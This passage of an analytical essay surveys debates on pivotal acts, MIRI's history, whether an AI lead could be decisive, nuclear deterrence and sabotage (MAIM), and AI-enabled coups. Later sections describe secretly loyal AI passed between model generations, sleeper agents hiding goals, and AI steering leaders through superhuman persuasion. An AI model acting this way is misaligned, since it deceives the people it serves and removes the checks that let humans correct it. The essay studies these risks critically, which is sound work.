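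Critch's point about intentions still holds despite these replies, because any fair comparison has to include the fear and distrust a plan causes along the way. The replies also don't refute his objection to assuming that the people who build AGI must enforce a ban on it. Critch has not shown that governments would agree in time, but Wentworth also gave no calculation to support his claim about orders of magnitude.

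### What a small team cannot check

Dai also argues that a well-meaning team should not trust itself, because some safety problems are "illegible", meaning hard to notice or to explain to the people who must decide. A small team could not be confident that it had found them all. A careful team would therefore never press the launch button, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that did press it would be reckless.

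He compares the problem to cryptography. Experts published proofs that certain systems were secure, and the whole research community had every incentive to look for mistakes. Years later, some turned out to be insecure because the proofs relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. AI alignment is much less well understood, and a team working fast and in secret would have far fewer people checking its work.

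A participant who sympathised with MIRI answered that experts can still build systems that are probably secure. If a team had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had found "a sane and moral process" for governing its use, he would want it to go ahead, even if that meant burning all the GPUs. Dai asked what that process would be and whether anyone had written it down. He didn't think one could exist if the team also needed speed and secrecy. He prefers the standard of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal that nobody build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

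Byrnes raised the best objection to all this, which is that a large international project might also miss hidden problems, give a few key people enormous power, and impose risks that most of the world rejects. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, listing the faults of a small team isn't enough. Dai would prefer to pause or slow down AI and use the time to work out how to handle it, a view he says he had already reached 12 years earlier. That avoids Byrnes's objection only if a slowdown is possible, so their disagreement is much the same as the one between Critch and Wentworth.

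### How power-seeking looks from outside

Richard Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky about pivotal acts in 2021, later extended the worry about intentions from one lab to the whole AI safety community. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, keep research and models secret, and, when hiring and awarding grants, favour people who share their concerns.

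Ngo stresses that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power, but he thinks the AI safety community does so more than most other advocacy groups. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power is useful for almost any result. They also feel that time is short and that others will not act until it is too late. And they have focused on recruiting a fairly uniform elite.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody is gathering power for good reasons, since selfish people offer good reasons too. Ngo thinks societies therefore tend to resist anyone who appears to be gaining power, whatever their motives. His examples are public criticism of labs that withheld their models, attacks on billionaire funders, journalists' hints at a conspiracy, and the rise of a movement for accelerating open-source AI. He expects these struggles to get harsher as more people realise how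 valuable control over AI is, because people who are very good at winning power will join in.

He advises putting more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power. He also wants the community to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. In a later addition, which he thought might matter most, he warned against believing that it is *your* job to ensure that everything goes well. People who believe this try to control others, who push back, which makes the first group more worried and more controlling. Critch describes a similar pattern in a lab that plans a pivotal act, but this one applies even to people who would never consider attacking anyone's computers.

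Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and several readers were annoyed to hear this from an employee of a company that was seeking far more power than any safety group. He then added a note saying that people mostly take it for granted that big companies want power. That is a fair point, but it doesn't remove his conflict of interest. After leaving the company, Ngo wrote that the most important lesson of the past decade was how AGI companies had captured "AI safety", so he is unlikely to have thought the safety community was the only group worth worrying about.

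Ngo's comparison with other movements is also hard to verify. A reader asked whether AI safety groups sought more power than the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one. Ngo pointed to the features he had listed but had no measurements. His claim about backlash does not depend on how the movements rank. One later reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought he had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of partisan politics in the United States once many voters cared about it. On that view, the community would face a political fight even if it gained more legitimacy.

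### Did MIRI aim to take over the world?

The discussion of Ngo's post turned into a dispute about MIRI's history. One commenter said MIRI had planned to build a godlike AI and use it to take over the world. Others called this grossly inaccurate and said the plan they knew of was to build an AI just powerful enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one, after which governments would carry on as before. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, said MIRI was drawing up a blueprint for others to use, as somebody might design a government agency without expecting to head it.

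Their opponents replied that stopping everyone else's AI would still require enough force to defy every government. They argued that a private group that tried it would start with something like terrorism and might end in insurrection when its own government tried to seize the AI. Much of this disagreement is about what "take over the world" means, but whether MIRI ever intended to build and use such an AI itself is a question of fact.

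MIRI's first stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky explained the reasoning: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." This wording deserves some caution because it comes from a summary of MIRI's history that a participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* generated with an AI search tool. Another participant had linked to the video itself. Dai also quotes a 2013 statement by MIRI that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating the AI.

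One participant in the earlier discussion recalled that from about 2004 to 2016, MIRI wanted the AI not only to stop its rivals but also to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then arrange the future according to what humanity would want on reflection. Some supporters made T-shirts with a line from Yudkowsky's fiction: "World domination is such an ugly phrase. I prefer world optimization." The shirts are weak evidence of what MIRI planned, but they do suggest that people around MIRI had noticed the plan could sound like world domination.

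MIRI had softened its official position by 2013. According to the AI-generated summary, under its new mission statement MIRI would put research, public awareness and advice first, and build a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary". Sometime between 2014 and 2016, it dropped its more ambitious plan in favour of a limited AI that would perform a pivotal act.

The evidence about who would have used that limited AI is much weaker. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembers suggesting in internal discussions that an AI could make billions of dollars, and being told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. But she did not claim to know whether MIRI meant to perform one itself. Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, thought it unlikely that MIRI meant to. But he said he knew much less about the four or five years when they kept most of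 their research confidential, and could not rule it out.

Dai's original post said that MIRI had planned "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". After talking to Habryka and Taylor, he changed this to "a world-altering Friendly AI". Nothing in the record suggests that MIRI's staff wanted to rule anyone, so the new wording is more accurate. But they did once hope to launch an AI more powerful than any government, without asking governments first.

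Ngo thought the dispute over MIRI's motives made little difference, because outsiders would resist that much power in any case. Another commenter imagined a communist group promising that it didn't care who built the AI, as long as the AI followed Marxist doctrine, but that promise would not reassure non-Marxists. Ngo also noted that MIRI's current policies would strongly centralise power, though governments would hold it and would have to agree to the policies first.

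## Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

People who want their own side to dominate through AI, and people who fear that someone else will, tend to assume that such dominance is possible. A lead in AI would be decisive only if five things were true. One actor would have to get far enough ahead, and turn better AI into military or economic power before its lead ran out. Its rivals would have to be unable to copy, steal or reinvent what it had. It would also have to neutralise the nuclear weapons of any country it wanted to dominate, and those countries would have to not attack first.

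If these five were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent. But they aren't independent, because an AI that improved fast enough to leave every rival behind would probably also be good at guarding secrets and designing weapons. The speed of the rise has effects that partly cancel out. A slow rise gives the leader time to build factories and arms, but it also gives rivals time to catch up or attack. A sudden rise surprises rivals but leaves the leader little time to build anything.

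Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by RAND, an American research institute, that lists decisive strategic advantage as one of five open questions about superintelligence. RAND thinks acting alone may be sensible if the advantage is achievable and the United States could keep it. If the technology spreads too easily, nobody will be able to dictate terms to the world. RAND therefore recommends a strategy called "Freedom of Action", in which the government would now fund AI safety, monitoring of advanced AI at home and abroad, ways to verify agreements, and emergency plans. It would choose later between options such as American dominance, joint development with China and a worldwide moratorium.

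This advice is sensible for a government that doesn't know whether a lead in AI would be decisive. But preparations that keep open the option of American dominance may look to China like the start of an attempt to achieve it.

### Getting far enough ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object to the idea that the AI race has a finish line. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, people who want to race seem to imagine some level at which an AI can overpower any AI one level below. But progress may be too smooth for that, and an actor might need an AI at level 30 to overpower rivals at level 15. The first country to build AGI would then gain very little if a rival built it a few months later.

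*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise argues that a decisive military advantage requires an extremely rapid leap in capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep up through their own projects. If AI instead spread through whole economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the benefits would go to the countries that used it well, which might not include the country that invented it.

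The American lead over China in AI is short. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. If AI began to speed up AI research, a lead of that size could become much larger or almost disappear, depending on who had the research-accelerating AI and for how long. Suppose one developer is six months ahead, and reaching a certain level of capability makes research ten times faster. If the follower speeds up only when it reaches that level itself, the leader will by then have made five years of progress at the old pace. If both speed up on the same day, the gap shrinks to about 18 days, for the reason Kokotajlo gave when he withdrew his argument.

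Comparisons of released models can also miss the actual gap between developers. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A company that kept its best model entirely for its own research could be further ahead than outsiders knew, although its rivals could be hiding models too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing Brundage and Werner, give a reason to expect gaps between AI developers to stay small. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up to it. Followers can also train their systems on answers from the leader's system. But better algorithms may not have the same diminishing returns. If each AI found a more efficient way to train the next, and the improvements didn't shrink too quickly, a large lead could still open up.

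Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that using AI to speed up AI research could give one state a lead that lasted for years or indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if all that labour made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

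Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that a state that started an intelligence explosion at full speed would probably lose control of it. They fear that officials would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million. They conclude that an intelligence explosion might not give anybody a decisive strategic advantage, because the runaway progress needed to create the gap also makes it less likely that a human government stays in charge. This is a good argument against a country's hopes of dominance, but it gives no reason to worry less about the case that worried Bostrom most, in which the AI itself holds the advantage.

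### Turning capability into power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast anyone could make these weapons.

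*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND paper, recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and mission command, which means letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Mass requires building factories, and mission command requires years of training. Advanced AI might speed up both, but a country that had it would still need to build the factories and train the troops.

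Another RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, likewise criticises national security officials for treating the whole competition with China as a sprint to build the first AGI. It proposes preparing for a "diffusion marathon", won by whoever gets AI into use most widely.

In *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, an interview carried by Homeland Security News Wire, RAND's Matan Chorev says he expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to turn an advantage in AI into geopolitical dominance, because both will still depend on other countries for resources, components and markets. He also expects the gap between the two countries and emerging powers to grow, since no emerging power has all the chips, money, talent and energy it would need to build frontier AI. AI could therefore leave the United States and China unable to dominate each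 other but much stronger than countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which might reasonably see that lead as decisive.

The case that a lead in AI could quickly be converted into power is strongest where the leader doesn't have to build anything. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI turns capital into labour: a country that already has many advanced chips could put a new model to work on all of them within days of finishing it, as if it had hired a large skilled workforce. This extra labour would be most useful for tasks done on computers, such as research, finance, intelligence and cyber operations, and less useful for physical work such as construction.

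Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, although cyber operations are the obvious candidate for a quick victory. Human hackers carried out those attacks, and an AI far better than any of them could achieve more. Given the record so far, though, anyone who expects a country to surrender because its computers have been disabled still bears the burden of proof.

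RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes between temporary gains from being first and advantages that reinforce themselves. It allows that AGI may differ from past technologies in ways that would let a leader make its early advantage last. A company that sells an excellent chatbot for a year before others match it has a temporary gain. If it spends the profits on most of the world's new chips and uses them to build its next model, its advantage has begun to reinforce itself.

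The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes that researchers have studied how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China less rigorously than the prospect of achieving AGI (CNAS, 2026). In the think tank's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes offers a framework for how either country might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. A country that built AGI might also be the first to suffer its accidents, put its own people out of work or frighten its allies, and these possible losses are easy to forget in a debate about who will build it first.

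### Copying, stealing and catching up

A lead based on secrets lasts only while the secrets are kept. The most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level would protect a company from top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They report that people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. Reaching level 4 or 5 would be difficult, and they think a few months of quick fixes would very likely not be enough.

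A government that stole the weights would also have to know how to use and improve them, though the stolen AI might help with that.

However, stealing a model does not give the thief the leader's computers. A thief with a tenth as many chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. If the number of copies doing AI research determines how fast the next model arrives, the original owner would start to pull ahead again immediately. To keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing, and each theft might alert the owner. Theft therefore threatens a lead in ideas more than a lead in computing power, which is one reason Anthropic and others care so much about chip exports.

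Better AI might also let a leading company end its security problems by using huge numbers of AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its own software. But its enemies would use their AI to look for the same weaknesses, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say nobody yet knows which side will benefit more. Repairing software also doesn't stop people with legitimate access from leaking secrets.

### Nuclear retaliation

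A country with far better armies and factories than its rivals would still have to worry about their nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an all-out war between the United States and China. The United States might win, but it doesn't start one because it isn't willing to lose, say, one major city. China can deter it this way because it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Katzke and Futerman conclude that no advantage over a nuclear power is decisive unless it removes this ability.

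Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state project power widely and subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn deterrence and leave rivals subject to that state's will. Only a strategic monopoly matches Bostrom's definition of decisive strategic advantage. Much of what politicians mean by winning the AI race could require only subnuclear dominance, with which a country could coerce most of the world but not a nuclear power such as Russia.

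A simple calculation shows how hard a strategic monopoly would be to achieve. Suppose a country can retaliate with 300 warheads and the leader's defences stop each one with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the defences could miss only about one warhead in 2,850. If the leader first destroyed nine-tenths of the warheads on the ground, the same 99 per cent defences would have about a 74 per cent chance of stopping the remaining 30. The leader would still run about a one-in-four risk of losing a city, and it would have to find nearly every weapon before attacking.

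An AI-enabled breakthrough might undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention much the same possibilities as Aschenbrenner, including better sensors and missile defences, but nobody has shown that any of them will work. The best-known attempt at a missile shield, the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the Cold War, spent a great deal of money without producing an impermeable defence. One human failure doesn't show what a superintelligence could do, but the other side would also respond, perhaps by building more warheads, moving them more often or hiding them better.

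The leader also could not rehearse a disarming strike against a whole country, though it could test an interceptor or a sensor. A president would have to order the strike based on an AI's prediction that it would work, though an AI acting for itself might have fewer doubts.

A country that fears being disarmed may behave dangerously long before anyone can disarm it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Geist and Lohn's finding that merely appearing able to disarm a rival might undermine deterrence. A government that suspects its nuclear weapons have become easy to find has reason to keep them ready to launch and to treat ambiguous warnings as real. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give priority to weapons that could survive an attack, so that neither side would be tempted to strike first. AI could undo that arrangement and make a crisis more dangerous without giving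 anyone dominance.

### Rivals who strike first

A rival that sees a decisive advantage coming has a strong reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman use this point to argue against racing to build superintelligence. They say a state can pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals think they can still win. But the case for racing assumes that states do understand, and secrecy is probably impossible for a project of that size. If rivals think they can still win, the race is close, and the first state may lose it.

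They suggest that a rival might risk a limited attack, perhaps by cyber or conventional means, in the hope that the victim would rather lose its AI project than fight a wider war. They don't claim that the rival would choose nuclear war over submission. The attack would have to come before the superintelligence existed. They point out that if deterrence still worked afterwards, the advantage would not have been decisive.

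SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a game-theoretic argument that a country falling behind in AI has little reason to attack as long as the benefits of AI are gradual, because a war would leave it worse off than second place would. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, the weaker country faces something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rivals therefore have the most reason to stop a leader when its lead is most likely to be decisive.

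Hendrycks and colleagues think states already live under a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state races toward a strategic monopoly, its rivals' survival is threatened whether it controls its AI or loses control of it. Those rivals will therefore sabotage the project, covertly if possible or openly if necessary. Because every superpower can expect its rivals to do this, none can achieve a monopoly.

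Their example is a proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for an American project to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. They argue that China could see such a facility from space and would not wait passively for the result. Building the datacentres deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it wouldn't protect the project from disloyal insiders.

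They want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what counts as escalation, building large datacentres far from cities and letting each other inspect projects. Inspections would help governments tell an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary AI service. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. It is meant to slow the most dangerous work and give countries a reason to accept verification.

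Deterrence by sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that relied on sabotage would have to act before its rival had the capability it feared, based on intelligence about what was happening inside the rival's computers. It might start a conflict over a commercial chatbot if it acted too early, but if it waited for proof, it might be too late to stop its rival. Inspections would help, but a state seeking a monopoly would be the least willing to allow them.

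Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotaging large datacentres can't stop people elsewhere from inventing better algorithms and chips. Developers would eventually be able to pass today's frontier without such large facilities, so deterrence would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. They also expect projects to become much harder to sabotage as the stakes rise. A rival that could no longer interfere quietly could only threaten missile strikes, and might carry them out because it wrongly believed that a particular datacentre was training something dangerous. The modest record of cyberattacks in wartime, which they also point out, is a reason to doubt both that a country could win quickly through AI hacking and that its rivals could stop a well-defended project without bombs.

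Another weakness of the idea is that all the important leaders have to believe in it. A president who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will neither sabotage a rival's project nor expect anybody to sabotage his own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as evidence that states contemplate preventive action. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the case also shows that a superpower may accept a dangerous rival even when it could probably have delayed the rival's programme.

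Some critics of MAIM would rather make a lead in AI less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction, with a constant danger of pre-emptive action. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the United States can ride out the transition without attacking anyone or halting its own progress. Frelinger says in RAND's podcast about the proposal, *AGI Rideout* (2026), that countries become unpredictable because the whole contest is about expectations, and that their fears about AGI are partly self-induced.

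Resilience is a good strategy if a rival's lead would be serious but survivable, because it would reduce the damage the rival could do and therefore the temptation to strike first. But if AGI would give its first owner complete domination, a resilient power grid would not protect anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues would have the better argument. The choice between the two strategies, like the choice to race, depends on whether a lead would be decisive.

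Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign scores to the outcomes of racing and not racing. In the usual picture, a country scores 4 if it alone races, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both countries race and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the better move whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the score for both racing from 2 to 1, because a race is so dangerous, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. With these scores, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

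| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

With these revised scores, though, racing is still never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better when the rival races, so the scores alone give no reason for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get that reason from a separate claim, that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Katzke and Futerman give a more direct reason. They think each country would do better if neither raced than if it raced alone, because the winner might lose control of its AI or see its own democracy collapse. Each would then hold back if it could verify that the other was doing so, a situation they call a trust dilemma.

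### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest thing to a historical test of the argument. It lasted four years, longer than any lead Anthropic hopes for in AI, but the United States did not come to dominate the world.

The United States struggled to turn its nuclear lead into power over the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders continued to defy it even after the American stockpile had grown beyond the first handful of bombs. In June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with nuclear weapons, they blockaded West Berlin, where American, British and French soldiers were stationed. The Americans and their allies spent almost a year flying in food and coal.

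The American government had the bomb but was unwilling to use it for the preventive war that Russell and von Neumann had supported. Such a war would have meant attacking a country that had been an ally a few years earlier, with no guarantee of winning quickly.

The Baruch Plan proposed exchanging the American nuclear monopoly for international control. The two sides disagreed about the veto and about who should go first. The United States would give up its bombs once international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists, helped by spies, were working on their own bomb. An AI leader that offered to share its power later would meet the same objection, because its rivals would have to stop first and trust it to keep the bargain once they had lost the means to enforce it.

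The case is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which sole possession of an extremely powerful technology is enough to rule the world. The Americans even had an advantage that no AI leader would have today, since no opponent could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also had no practical way to bomb American laboratories, whereas China or Russia could strike an American datacentre.

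The years after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, would be a good guide if AI turned out to be a single remarkable weapon. They are a weaker guide the more AI resembles a general increase in everything a country can do. An atomic bomb could destroy a city but could not design a better bomb, run a factory, persuade a foreign public or find the Soviet Union's spies. A superintelligence might do all of these, so its owner could use it without mass killing, and the lead might grow instead of running out. Those years are also a poor guide to an AI acting for itself, which might not share Truman's reasons for holding back.

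The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was brief, but it still frightened the Soviet Union into a crash programme to build its own. A lead in AI seems likely to provoke rivals in a similar way, whether or not it turns out to be decisive.

### What to watch for

Some of the uncertainty will shrink as AI improves. These are the observations that would do most to settle each part of the argument.

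| For a lead to be decisive | Signs that this is happening | Signs that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| One actor gets far enough ahead | The leader's private models speed up its research much more than anyone else's, and followers need longer each year to match it | Followers match each new model sooner as research speeds up |
| Capability becomes power in time | Output of weapons, chips or electricity jumps within a year of a breakthrough in AI | New designs pile up while factories take as long as ever to build |
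| Rivals can't copy or steal it | Independent teams with a state's resources repeatedly fail to steal a leading model | A stolen or imitated model appears within weeks, and its new owner has the chips to use it widely |
| The leader can neutralise nuclear retaliation | Realistic exercises find nearly all hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and defences stop almost every test missile | Simple changes in how a country hides its weapons defeat the newest sensors |
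| Rivals don't strike first | Rivals watch the lead turn into military strength and respond only with protests or negotiations | Governments sabotage leading AI projects or openly threaten to attack them |

Outsiders can already follow some of the evidence, such as how soon competitors match a new model and how long it takes to build a factory. The evidence about submarines and sabotage is mostly secret. A government might have to decide whether to attack before it knew whether its deterrent still worked, and its rival might not know either.

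## Whether using the advantage means disempowering governments

An actor with a decisive lead might want only to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. How much power this would take away from governments depends on the method. The actor could destroy AI chips, monitor large computers by force, persuade governments to stop, or get them to sign a treaty. Any of these might end the race if it worked, but the consequences for a state that refused to cooperate would be very different under each.

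### Four ways to stop other projects

An AI that destroyed AI chips worldwide, as in Yudkowsky's stock example, would give the chips' owners and their governments no chance to refuse, so a nuclear-armed state could only respond afterwards. Its leaders would have just learned that somebody else's AI could destroy hardware in their most secure buildings, and they wouldn't know whether their missiles were next. They might retaliate if they could tell who was responsible. If they started making new chips under guard instead, the attacker would have to strike again or give up on the ban. This control need not last forever, but the attacker would decide when it was safe to stop.

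Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive AI advantage to undermine another country's survival. They think a government that feared this might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely such a war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. An attack on chips would not necessarily threaten any country's survival, but the victim's government could not be sure of that in the first hours.

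Monitoring every large computer by force would be less destructive but more intrusive. Whoever did it would need access to datacentres in countries that had refused it, and would see commercial secrets and probably military ones. If China or Russia kept them out, they could bomb the datacentres and risk retaliation, or leave a gap in which a dangerous project could grow. To avoid both risks, they would have to neutralise the country's nuclear weapons first, which would disempower its government by any standard.

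The monitoring would also become more intrusive over time, because better methods let developers get the same result from fewer chips. If a dangerous AI needed 10,000 chips and that number halved every year, it would need about 300 after five years and about 10 after ten. Monitors who started by inspecting large datacentres would eventually have to search offices, unless they also policed research or somebody solved the alignment problem first.

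Persuasion seems gentler because each government would decide for itself, but whether it had really consented would depend on how the AI persuaded it. A government would have consented in the ordinary sense if it could check the arguments with its own scientists, hear the other side and change its mind later, but not if the AI had studied its president for months and steered him into signing with flattery and false reports. One defender of pivotal acts pictured an aligned AI using superhuman persuasion, without deception or mind control, to talk the world out of a disastrous course. Outsiders would struggle to tell that from manipulation, since the AI would be better at arguing than anyone who checked its arguments.

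An unconvinced nuclear power could continue its AI project, and it might treat the persuasion campaign as an attack on its government. The persuaders would then have to keep arguing or use force. Governments they had persuaded might not stay persuaded, because leaders lose elections and change their minds. The AI would have to persuade each new leader, or the governments would have to turn their agreement into a treaty.

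A treaty would have the consent of the governments that signed it, though not necessarily of their citizens or of the companies it restrained. The hardest case would be a nuclear-armed state that refused to sign. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of it and built nuclear weapons. But a single exception might defeat a ban on superintelligence, if one unsafe project could kill everybody. The members could offer the holdout a share of AI's benefits or refuse to sell it chips. If they bombed its datacentres instead, its government would be no better off than under forcible monitoring by a single power, though more countries would have approved the attack.

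Unlike the other methods, a treaty lets governments agree in advance on how the controls will end. The halt Barnett and Scher propose might last for decades, but governments would decide together when to lift it.

### A world government with one law

A critic of MIRI's plans argued that any real pivotal act would turn the team behind the AI into a world government. Another objected that MIRI's talk of having an AI perform a few specific tasks really meant using a superintelligent weapon to impose its makers' will on everyone else. Defenders reply that an AI that only blocked dangerous projects would leave governments free to collect taxes, run courts and even fight wars.

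Both sides can be right about the same arrangement. Under British rule, hundreds of Indian princes kept their thrones, courts and revenues while Britain controlled their defence and foreign relations. A ban on dangerous AI would cover much less, and its enforcer would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense unless it also controlled things like taxes and territory. But an enforcer able to overrule both the US and Chinese governments on datacentres could probably overrule them on budgets and borders too. Governments would keep their other powers only because the enforcer chose not to take them. Soares's hope that the winners would hand the larger questions back to humanity depends on the same restraint.

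The critic's claim is too strong if it means that every sufficient act creates an enforcer. A treaty doesn't create one unless its members set one up. Defenders who imagined peaceful persuasion usually had in mind an act that interferes with nobody, much like Arbital's example of a team running copied researchers on fast computers. That act would be harmless to governments only if the team had a long enough lead to finish before anyone else launched something dangerous. Otherwise, the team would have to stop its rival or risk the disaster it was trying to prevent.

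The critic who objected to the weapon wanted people to try hard for a consensual agreement and consider less consensual methods only if that failed. The defender, who by then also favoured international agreements, asked how anyone would know when the attempt had failed. By the time everyone was sure, it would probably be too late to try anything else. A government could prepare to use force as a fallback during the talks, but that would give other governments reason to doubt its good faith.

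### Seizing power at home

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. The plotters don't need to defeat foreign nuclear weapons, so they may be able to succeed with a much smaller lead than a country would need to dominate the world. The research organisation Forethought warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could happen even in established democracies, and that one person might be able to do it alone.

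Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. Forethought thinks AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. It estimates that if AI systems needed no more computing power than the human brain by 2030, one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. These could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, because each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person. But until there were large numbers of robots, most copies could only do computer work, so soldiers would keep their power to refuse for longer than office staff.

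One risk factor in the study is AI that is loyal to an institution's leader. In an illustrative scenario, military officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots will therefore sometimes obey an illegal order that helps the head of state seize power, even if nobody was planning a coup when the officials bought them.

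Another is hidden loyalty. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until secretly loyal AI was running military equipment. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their true goals until they can act on them. This shows that an AI can hide a goal, but not that it would get through an army's tests or reliably pass the goal on to its successors.

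The study's remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few executives or officials might keep it to themselves, citing security, then use it to design weapons, plan a political campaign or hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control much of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to plot to seize power. Amodei has also said AI companies might do so. A president commands the army but may need a company's help to get the best AI, and a chief executive has the AI but no army, so close ties between the two could be more dangerous than either alone. The scenarios assume AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and AI loyal to a plotter matters much less if governments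 and armies never come to rely on it.

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties, protect them even from senior executives, and share their capabilities with several independent parties. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make this necessary.

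Rules about what an AI will refuse to do are fragile, because whoever trains the AI can retrain it. Dividing control is more credible, but it helps only if the loyal part of the army can stop the rest. Suppose three suppliers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of selling robots that secretly obey a plotter. The chance that he controls all three batches is one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one is 27 per cent. One batch could be enough if a few battalions can carry out a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It hopes leaders will support the safeguards now, while none of them knows who would prevail.

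Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the study, described on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, how people could lose power without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, but party insiders rely on biased AI systems run by big technology companies to choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters elect whoever offers the best handouts. This would be harder to resist than soldiers in the streets, because it need not break any law and many people would be content. Qureshi writes in a summary of the episode that one remedy that interests Hadshar is giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

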